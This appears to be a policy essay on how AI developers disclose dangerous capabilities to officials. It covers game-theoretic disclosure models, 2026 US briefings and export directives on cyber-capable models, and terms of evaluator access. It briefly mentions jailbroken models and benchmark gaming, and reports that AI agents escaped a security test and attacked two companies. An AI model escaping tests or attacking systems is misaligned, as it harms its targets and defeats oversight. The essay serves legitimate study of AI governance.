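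Smith thinks that disclosure costs better explain silence when managers obviously have the information, and that Dye's explanation suits cases such as drug trials, whose results arrive at times outsiders cannot predict. Both situations occur in AI. Officials can assume that a leading developer has tested a new model's hacking skills, but they had much less reason to expect the cryptographic discoveries that American developers disclosed in late 2026.

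### When the audience rewards capability

Investors and customers may want the same ability that worries officials, such as skill at finding weaknesses in software. The developer therefore wants investors and customers to believe that its model scores high on this ability, which is the opposite of its incentive with officials.

If disclosure doesn't reduce a developer's payoff, every developer except the one at 0 discloses. If it reduces the payoff by 10, developers below a threshold T stay silent, and their average is T/2. A developer at the threshold gets T − 10 by disclosing and T/2 by staying silent, and these are equal when T is 20. If disclosure doesn't reduce the payoff but there is an even chance that no test took place, the threshold is 41.4, which is 100 minus the earlier threshold of 58.6.

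| | Audience fears the capability | Audience rewards the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is free | Only a developer at 100 may stay silent | Only a developer at 0 may stay silent |
| Disclosure costs 10 points | Silent above 80; silence read as 90 | Silent below 20; silence read as 10 |
| Even chance of no test | Silent above 58.6; silence read as 58.6 | Silent below 41.4; silence read as 41.4 |

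A developer whose model scores 85 would like to tell its customers but not officials, and a public report reaches both. If the developer gains more in sales from each point than it loses through restrictions, it will publish high scores and hide low ones, and a warning of danger may also serve as advertising. Officials would then be wrong to take silence as a sign of danger, because it would suggest a weak model.

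Private channels let a developer tell different audiences different things. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models firms and political campaigners that choose what to reveal after learning each recipient's preferences. Recipients can benefit because they may hear what is relevant to them. How much they benefit depends partly on competition among senders and on whether recipients are wary. An official who receives a tailored briefing can ask what the company told its largest customers.

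### Statements that nobody can check

Cheap talk is a statement that has no direct consequences for the speaker and that the recipient cannot check. If every developer wants officials to estimate its models' risk as low as possible, all of them will say that their models are safe, and officials will learn nothing from these statements.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can carry some information if the two sides' interests partly overlap. Suppose the developer wants officials' estimate to be close to the truth, because an unprepared government would be bad for everyone, but would prefer it to be 10 points too low. (In the standard version, the developer's loss grows with the square of the gap between the officials' estimate and the one it prefers.) The developer cannot credibly report an exact number, because officials would expect it to understate the figure.

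A developer can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 70. Officials would then estimate 35 for "below" and 85 for "above". If the danger is exactly 70, the developer wants officials to estimate 60, which is 25 points from either estimate, so it has no preference. Developers with a danger level below 70 prefer the lower estimate and those above 70 prefer the higher one, so nobody gains by lying. If the developer wanted an estimate 25 or more points too low, even this crude message would not be credible.

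Federal and state laws penalise some false statements to officials, so lying to them usually carries some risk. These penalties work best on statements that someone could later show to be false. An official therefore learns more from "The model solved none of 40 intrusion tasks" than from "we are confident in our safeguards", even before anyone checks the claim.

### When several parties hold the evidence

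In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows one model with a lower lifetime cost. The buyer would learn more if a rival salesman could show what the chart leaves out. Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that if the people supplying information have opposed interests and can all prove the same facts, the person receiving it can reach the right answer without being especially sceptical.

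In the danger example, suppose an outside evaluator has seen the developer's test and wants officials to take the danger seriously. If both stay silent, officials assume the number is 50, the naive estimate. If the true number is lower, say 30, the developer reveals it to reassure officials, and if it is higher, say 85, the evaluator reveals it to warn them.

This condition is hard to meet in AI because rivals usually have no access to an unreleased model and may share the developer's interests. Companies that all want light regulation have no reason to contradict one another about a danger that all their models share, although each might point out a flaw that only a competitor's model has. The people who have the evidence and might want to reveal it are mostly employees, government testers and contracted evaluators, and confidentiality agreements can silence them.

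### Whether recipients are sceptical enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in a laboratory. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to the receiver or stay silent, but could not misreport it. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a more accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a higher guess.

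In theory, only a sender with a 1 stays silent, and the receiver guesses 1. A receiver who drew no conclusion from silence would guess 3, the average of all five numbers. Senders with a 1 or a 2 would then gain by hiding their number, and the hidden numbers would average 1.5.

The senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders withheld a number, and the senders exploited this.

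Unravelling stops if officials are even moderately credulous. In the case of free disclosure, if officials' estimate for silent developers were halfway between the naive 50 and those developers' true average, they would read silence as about 67. Every developer above 67 would then stay silent, and the true average of those developers would be 83.

The laboratory game was far simpler than AI policy, and officials have more at stake than the experimental subjects did. Officials also get less of the feedback that helped those subjects, because they rarely find out what a silent company knew. An article in VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". An agency can help its own staff do this by recording which questions a developer left unanswered and returning to them when the facts emerge.

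### The costs and benefits in practice

The models represent everything a developer might lose by disclosing as a single number. Real developers have to weigh several considerations, most of which can favour either disclosing or withholding.

| What is at stake | Why a developer might say less | Why it might say more |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Details of a method can help competitors copy it | A result without the method can show a lead and discourage competitors |
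| Restrictions on release | Officials may seek delays or limits, and restrictions have followed some briefings | Officials who have time to prepare may need fewer restrictions |
| Liability | A written finding can help prove that the company knew of a danger | A company that warned people is harder to accuse of concealment |
| Reputation | The public may associate the company with the danger | The company may look candid, or technically ahead |
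| Contracts | Customers and insurers may demand safeguards or charge more | Buyers may prefer a supplier whose risks they can assess |
| Trust | A frank company can look worse than a rival that says little | Officials may give more weight to a company whose past statements proved accurate |

Developers have more to gain and more to lose from disclosure as their models improve. In comments to a California working group in 2025, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties organisation, argued that better models may strengthen the case for silence. Better models earn more, so delaying them loses more revenue, and their hazardous abilities make disclosure riskier for the company's reputation. CDT cited an index on which the average developer met 37 of 100 transparency indicators in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. It also cited reports from early 2025 that Google had broken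 a promise to publish reports on significant new models and was releasing models faster than safety reports. These examples fit CDT's argument, but they cannot separate the effect of more capable models from that of stronger competition.

A company with a trade secret sometimes gains by announcing its success. Smith distinguishes between good news that harms competitors and good news that helps them. A company that has cut its costs through a private innovation wants competitors to know, because they may scale back. A company that has discovered strong demand for a product others can make would rather keep quiet. In AI, a lead that depends on a secret training method resembles the private innovation. Demonstrating that known methods can produce a valuable ability is more like revealing the demand, because other developers learn that the attempt is worth making.

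Smith also describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which a rival or regulator will harm a company if its news is too good. In some equilibria, the company discloses only moderate results. A developer with investors to impress and officials to reassure might do the same.

A reporting duty can also change what companies disclose voluntarily. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) uses the distinction between sensitive and harmless information to explain why managers who hold both disclose selectively, and how new reporting requirements affect their choices. An agency that adds a required item should therefore check whether developers stop volunteering something else.

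Buyers and insurers can give developers a financial reason to disclose. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) points to insurance against cyberattacks, where insurers lower premiums for companies with good security and may refuse to cover those without it. The paper also proposes independent audits to reassure outsiders without exposing proprietary technology. In the numerical example, an audit that cut the cost of disclosure from 10 points to 2 would raise the threshold from 80 to 96, so only the most dangerous 4% of models would stay hidden. Insurance is less promising for catastrophic risks because, as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, insurers find it hard to assess opaque systems and failures that spread through many companies using the same model.

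A developer may also respond to these incentives with token disclosure. CDT calls it "transparency-washing" when a company publishes something without giving anything up and nobody can use it to hold the company to account. A developer that publishes only a label such as "medium risk" gets some credit for openness without revealing the score, the test or any doubts about either.

### Does disclosure speed up rivals?

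Some researchers worry that disclosure could make AI development more dangerous by letting competitors know how close they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

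Two other quantities drive the result. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not mind at all, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The range of capability is the most that skill can add to a score, while skipping every precaution adds 1. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Range of capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
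|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams are the ones that cut corners, so the risk is high only if all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, a strong leader will also cut corners if the second team is close behind. Making capabilities public therefore makes the race more dangerous in the first two rows, but safer in the last row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less. The race is safest in every row when no team knows even its own capability, but developers that test their own models cannot choose this.

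In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) objected to the assumption that the highest score always wins. Because research involves luck, they gave the laggard a chance of winning. They also introduced "decisiveness", which measures how much a small lead raises the probability of winning. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins about 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6 and 99% at 50.

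This changes the conclusion because public information, which still leads close rivals to cut corners, also shows distant rivals that they have little to gain from racing. As decisiveness falls, shortcuts help less, and rivals who know each other's capabilities become careful sooner than rivals who don't. In the high-enmity case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information increases the danger only when decisiveness exceeds 6.

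The paper illustrates its model with historical cases. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, prioritised its own satellite programme in response. South Africa built nuclear weapons secretly and did not prompt its rivals to do the same. Most countries that could build such weapons but are visibly far behind the nuclear powers have stayed within the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

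In the remaining case, Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were producing long-range missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the build-up might not have happened if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims, but they could not have done so because the claims were false. The case is better evidence of the harm done by an unverified boast. All four examples were also chosen to fit the model, so they cannot test it.

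In other models, too, the effect of information depends on the gap between rivals. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sustain itself, but when the prize for leading is large, it works only for some sizes of gap.

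The racing argument is much stronger against publishing a capability than against reporting it confidentially. Rivals learn nothing from a filing that stays inside an agency, though it could still affect a race between countries if officials learn that a foreign competitor is close and press their own developers to hurry. A developer can also reduce the risk by describing the danger and the safeguard publicly but not the method, or by delaying publication until competitors have reached the same point. Once a model is on sale, rivals can measure most of its abilities themselves, so the developer gains little by staying silent about those.

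### Where the models fit AI poorly

The unravelling argument assumes that a developer with a safe model can prove that it is safe. In AI, proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder than proving that it has one. Suppose a developer can prove only that its model scores at least a certain number for danger. No developer wants to show officials that, so all of them stay silent and officials keep their original estimate of 50. Unravelling works much better with investors, who want proof that a model has an ability, which a developer can provide. Officials who want to rule out a danger need access to the model, or at least to records of how hard the testers tried to find the danger.

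An AI developer also chooses which tests to run and how much to spend on them, whereas in Dye's model luck determines who has information. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a sender that investigates in secret and has a limited ability to misreport. The receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered, but this leaves out whatever the sender never investigated. If a bad result would trigger a legal duty or delay a release, a company may prefer not to run the test.

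Danger also has to be measured by several results, so a developer with ten of them can publish the three most reassuring without stating anything false. To apply the theory, officials would have to know the full list of tests and ask about each missing result.

When a developer's silence makes investors suspicious, they can immediately pay less for its shares. Officials usually need legal powers to respond, which the EU AI Office has and CAISI lacks. If officials cannot act on their suspicion, the developer loses little by staying silent, even if they understand what its silence implies.

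The models also predict more secrecy than companies practise. Smith cites a 2020 study in which Jeremy Bertomeu, Iván Marinovic and Paul Ma found that standard disclosure models could not explain how often managers forecast bad news. In these models, managers care only about today's share price. Smith suggests that real managers may also want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit if bad news comes out late. Both motives apply to AI developers, which deal with the same few officials each time they develop a new AI system, but they are weaker for a company that expects one release to decide its future.

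## Briefing officials before a release

A developer can privately brief officials on a new capability weeks before any law requires a report. The developer also decides who hears about it, what they see and what they take away. Anthropic and OpenAI briefed US officials repeatedly in 2026 on models that were unusually good at finding flaws in software. By the end of June, President Trump had signed an order on reviewing such models. His administration had also forced two of them off the market and asked OpenAI to hold back a third.

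### The spring briefings

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious security flaws and write attacks to exploit them. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of this risk. It gave selected companies and organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software first.

Anthropic briefed senior officials across the US government on what the model could do for attackers and defenders before anyone outside the company used it, a spokesperson said in heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also spoke by phone with the heads of seven technology companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, about how to respond if AI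 came to favour attackers. Two anonymous sources described the call to CNBC, and Anthropic declined to comment on it. Neither the sources nor the spokesperson said what evidence the officials saw.

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of the largest US banks to alert them to the model. The government asked banks with access, including Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, to use it to search for vulnerabilities, so they could check Anthropic's claims on software they knew well. Ten days after the announcement, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was planning to meet Amodei about Mythos (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*).

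OpenAI soon presented a competing model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to a more technical audience. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that about 50 cyber defence staff from across the federal government attended a demonstration in Washington. Most of them oversee day-to-day security work. OpenAI had begun offering the model to vetted defenders the week before, with fewer restrictions on cyber tasks than its widely available version.

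A demonstration can show that a model performs the tasks presented, but the company chooses those tasks. Attendees could apply to use GPT-5.4-Cyber through the same vetting as commercial customers. An agency that passed could find out how often the model missed flaws in the agency's systems or reported flaws that did not exist. The event was partly a sales pitch. OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, told the audience that the company hoped to work with departments on their most important uses. The public learned about the event from the press, which reported who spoke and how agencies could get access, but not what the model did in the demonstration.

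OpenAI and Anthropic also gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. In Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, a committee aide said the sessions covered recent models, what they meant for critical infrastructure, and Chinese efforts to copy American models. OpenAI said it had held several other briefings that week for committees in both chambers and for the White House. None of the accounts mentions a test result or whether staff received any data.

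Committee members attended a different briefing that week on jailbroken models, whose users have bypassed the built-in safeguards. They saw how such a model could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary", and members said the session made regulating AI feel more urgent to them. But to judge how much the model adds to what an attacker could find elsewhere, they would have needed a comparison with a search engine or an older model.

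### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June because of the concerns that Mythos had raised, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal (2026). Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross led the work. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps, according to its text on the White House website:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber tasks. They also set the threshold at which it becomes a covered frontier model.
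2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. The director of the NSA decides.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary, so a developer can decline every step and release its model anyway.

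The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no length for the trusted-partner stage, so a developer that followed every step could wait well over 30 days before selling the model to the public.

A draft order that Trump declined to sign in May would have given testers 90 days to review a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and an earlier draft would have made the review mandatory. Testers now have at most 30 days, which makes it harder for them to show that a model lacks an ability.

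Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder to game, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. But secrecy also prevents a developer from measuring its own model against the threshold when it prepares a briefing. Agencies have to share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer could learn that its model was covered without learning which result led to that decision.

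The process also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order gives officials access to a model but does not call for a written report on it.

Lawyers doubted that the process would feel voluntary. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, warned that companies that stayed out could be less likely to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* added the risks of national security scrutiny and reputational damage. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, told The Register that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies it was in conflict with. Anthropic was already in such a conflict,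 having sued after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a compulsory power against Anthropic. The company had just released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was available to far fewer customers. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

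A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of one possible jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find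 them too. It also said that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped it test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

This time officials were making a serious claim without giving Anthropic written evidence. But the company had a product to defend, and outsiders could not check its account of what officials said. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives supported part of that account, writing to the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". On 26 June, Anthropic said the government had let it restore Mythos 5 to some trusted US organisations. The government lifted the remaining restrictions at the end of June, after Anthropic had added cybersecurity safeguards. It is not clear whether the talks had exposed a real weakness or the company had accepted extra safeguards to get its products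 back.

OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the action against Anthropic, and the White House had previewed the model's abilities. Two White House offices then requested, but did not order, that OpenAI release it only to a small set of government-approved partners, Axios reported on 25 June in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spoken to Altman the day before and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

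OpenAI agreed and began a limited release on 26 June. Reports differ on how much control the government had over the customer list. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first. A Reuters story in TechCentral said that OpenAI had vetted the partners and shared their details with the authorities. Altman told his staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to a memo The Information obtained.

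The public release followed on 9 July. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not detail them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what worried officials or whether the changes fixed it, and a rival preparing a similar model could not learn from them.

### The July briefings and the unpublished framework

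Altman returned to Washington in July to preview Astra, OpenAI's next family of models. The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) reports that he met Senators Bernie Moreno, Jon Husted and Raphael Warnock on 29 July and was due to see Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee. Semafor reported that he also planned to meet Bessent and Lutnick.

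The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra* says three people told The Information that OpenAI had stressed Astra's ability to coordinate several agents over long periods on hard problems, such as advanced mathematics. Nobody at the meetings could have confirmed in an hour how reliably the agents did this. OpenAI gave outsiders something to examine on 1 August, when it said that an internal version of Astra had produced advances on ten open mathematical problems. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model, but a correct proof does not show whether the model could also break into a network.

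OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a security test and attacked two companies, but Altman said he discussed this with senators only "a little bit". Public accounts of the July briefings focus on work, agents and mathematics, although officials may have heard more about hacking in private. A week before the briefings, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set out part of the agenda, highlighting the new models' capabilities for "work and scaling work", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). By early September, OpenAI had designated Astra the first model at its "critical" level for cyber capability.

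Meanwhile, officials were completing the framework that Executive Order 14409 had called for. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed at the start of August that the framework was final but gave no details. The administration presented it to companies on 4 August and did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

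The most detailed public description comes from Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. She drew on other news reports and on people familiar with the framework:

- It covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but officials have not clearly defined either condition.
- Developers should submit a model that is as close to ready for launch as possible, rather than an early checkpoint.
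- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, which lasts up to 30 days.
- The model stays in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.

Testing a nearly finished model tells officials more about the product customers will get, since developers often add safeguards late. But officials then see the model when the company has less time to fix a problem and more reason to resist a delay. If the reports are right, the limits on employees would restrict a developer's internal use of its model while the government tests it, which could matter more than the 30 days.

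OpenAI put Astra through the government's voluntary review. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman said "we of course did it" and called the process productive.

### Do restrictions discourage candour?

A briefing is of little use to officials who cannot act on it. The administration argued for limiting GPT-5.6 because a model as capable as Mythos needs adequate safeguards before millions of people can use it, and a limit before release disrupts fewer customers than a recall afterwards. The delay was also short, as OpenAI went from limited to general release in 13 days, and Altman expected the process to be "much smoother" the next time.

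Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic objected to testing itself. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he didn't like the government choosing OpenAI's customers. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Both wanted to know the rules in advance. Gold's CNN article *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reported that companies were unsure which agency was in charge, because the White House had dealt with OpenAI and the Commerce Department had dealt with Anthropic.

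By Anthropic's account, the directive resulted from a jailbreak that somebody reported after Fable 5's release, so the government was not punishing the company for anything it had admitted in a briefing. However, weeks of testing with the same government had not prevented the directive. The limits on GPT-5.6 are a clearer example of disclosure leading to a restriction, because officials had seen the model's abilities and gave them as the reason.

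Developers can plan for a fixed waiting period that applies to every model of similar ability. Unexplained bans are more likely to make developers secretive, since a company may hope to avoid one by attracting less attention. The unpublished framework does little to reduce uncertainty about bans for companies that have not seen it. If reports that open models are excluded are accurate, a developer could also avoid the review by releasing a model's weights for anyone to download, which it can never reverse.

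Restrictions have not stopped developers from taking part. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 in June, briefed officials on Astra in July and submitted it for review by early September. But a company worried about restrictions would probably keep attending meetings and volunteer less, because officials can more easily tell that it skipped a meeting than that it left out its worst test result.

### How one claim about Mythos changed

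At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Senator Warner made an alarming claim about an AI model, which he attributed to General Joshua Rudd, head of the NSA and US Cyber Command. Later that month, a US official who asked not to be named gave the AP a more limited account.

| | Warner's statement | The official's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Mythos did | "Broke into" systems | Identified vulnerabilities |
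| Which systems | "Almost all of our classified systems" | Highly sensitive and secure government systems, with no number or share |
| How long it took | "Not in weeks but in hours" | Hours to identify certain vulnerabilities |
| Circumstances | None given in the quoted remark | A testing exercise with US intelligence agencies through Project Glasswing |

Finding a vulnerability is only part of a break-in. An attacker also has to reach the vulnerable system, write code that exploits the flaw and get past any other defences. Classified networks are usually separate from the internet, so reaching them can be the hardest part. If the testers gave Mythos source code or a connection inside the network, they removed an obstacle that a real attacker would face.

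The official's correction was that finding flaws within hours did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. The official did not say that Mythos had failed to break in. It may have exploited some of the flaws later, or nobody may have asked it to try. The official also did not say how many systems the testers examined or how many of these were classified.

It is unclear who introduced the error, if there was one. Rudd may have described the test loosely, or Warner may have shortened a careful description. The anonymous official may also have wanted to play down an embarrassing result. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment, so readers had to choose between Senator Warner's secondhand account and the anonymous official's correction.

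The two accounts would lead to different policies. If a model can break into most classified networks in hours, the government might need to disconnect some of them immediately. If it can find flaws quickly when the networks' owners give it access, the owners should give it access and repair the flaws it finds, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing.

### What makes a briefing informative

A one-page record of the test would have made Warner's claim much easier to check. It could have listed the number of systems, the access Mythos had, the flaws it found, how many it exploited, and the time and human help each step took. Even if the record had stayed classified, Warner's staff could have compared his wording with it before the hearing.

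For other briefings, a useful record would also include the model's version, whether its safeguards were on, and which tasks it failed. It should separate what the developer measured from what the developer expects. If an agency keeps such records, a new official can compare a company's earlier claims with what happened after release.

If briefings are recorded in writing, companies may say less for fear of triggering a formal duty, and lawyers may make the account duller and more guarded than a conversation. One solution is to keep the discussion confidential and write down only the results and open questions. Officials and the developer could also agree on a few accurate sentences for public use, so that a senator who wanted to warn people would have something reliable to say. Agencies can make a limited public statement about a secret finding, as three did in December over the cryptographic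 discoveries.

The best evidence is something recipients can keep using after the briefing. In the Mythos case, banks and agencies with access to the model could test the company's claims on their own software. Officials would learn less from logs or a sample of failed attempts, but still far more than from a slide showing the best result.

The people who attend determine which questions come up. The security staff at OpenAI's demonstration deal with false alarms and old systems every week, and would know to ask about them. Ministers and senators have more power to act on the answers but may not recognise when an answer is evasive. An agency can send both, or have its specialists meet the developer first and give the senior official a short list of questions.

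Developers will have to answer some questions after the meeting. In July, a senator might have asked Altman whether the model involved in the recent break-ins was related to Astra, what OpenAI had changed since, and how it had tested the change. OpenAI might not have known yet. If the senator's office had written down the questions and a date for the reply, it would later have had either answers or a clear record that OpenAI hadn't provided them.

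Officials should also hear from someone other than the developer. Separate sessions, like those for the House committee staff, let them ask each company about its rival's claims without putting the two in one room. For risks that all the companies' models share, officials need to hear from government testers or independent specialists before acting. In June, the cybersecurity experts disputed how unusual Anthropic's models were, but only after the government had forced the company to disable them.

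### Who was not in the room

Smaller developers had little part in the discussions that produced the framework. Forlini's sources said several smaller companies attended on 4 August alongside Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan's source, however, said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. Some makers of open models do not know whether they could submit their models. They worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval, although staying outside the framework also lets them avoid a delay.

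Congress and the public also had to rely on leaks. On 9 September, 28 groups from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but asked for the standards, requirements and structure. The groups argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that legislators needed the framework to write their own rules. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had already sued to enforce its Freedom of Information Act request. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

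The administration could publish most of what the groups wanted without revealing any test questions. Developers need to know whom to contact, what to submit and how to challenge a decision, and publishing that information would not help anyone cheat on the benchmark.

The foreign governments that received briefings were mostly close US allies. OpenAI offered sessions on GPT-5.4-Cyber to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that includes no EU country. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security was examining Mythos in April, and its president, Claudia Plattner, expected upheaval in how organisations deal with vulnerabilities. The EU AI Office has a legal right to a report before a model goes on the European market, but that does not entitle it to join earlier talks in Washington.

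The June directive showed how easily a foreign regulator could lose access. It barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic described no exception for allied governments. If there was none, British testers who had helped examine Fable's safeguards before launch could no longer use the model to check whether the reported jailbreak worked.

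## Giving government testers and outside evaluators access

Outsiders who can use a model can check a developer's claim by repeating the developer's own test or by running a new one with tasks the developer did not choose. A new test may also reveal abilities that the developer missed or left out of its report. UK AISI writes its own tests and keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation (techUK, 2024).

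The terms of access matter most when a developer says its model lacks a dangerous ability, because testers who fail to find the ability may just have had too little time or freedom.

### The terms of a test

Developers and testers usually agree on terms before a test begins. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have to test it. It also proposes three levels of access.

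| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Very little | A minor update, or a model that poses low systemic risk |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word | A substantial amount | A significant jump in capability |
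| AL3 (white-box) | Also see all the internal workings and train the model further | Comprehensive details | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Letting testers train a model further matters because the model may refuse a request that it would answer after a little extra training. Testers who can only send prompts could miss a danger that someone who stole the weights would soon find. Charnock and colleagues matched their access levels to the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means.

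The developer also decides which checkpoint to supply. An early checkpoint gives testers more time, but it may be weaker than the model released to customers.

Testers need access to the model both with and without its safeguards to judge how much safety depends on them. Testing with the safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer could get from the model, but it reveals little about the underlying capability, because a model that refuses to answer a question about a pathogen may still be able to answer it. Testing with the safeguards off shows what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them or stolen the weights.

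Internal documents help testers decide what to test. If they know the developer gave its model only a small computing budget in a hacking test, they can repeat the test with a larger one. Details of the safeguards and the developer's own results can also show what the developer missed.

The agreement should also specify who may publish the findings and what the developer may cut. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. These terms are hard to set because the same fact can be a trade secret and evidence of a risk.

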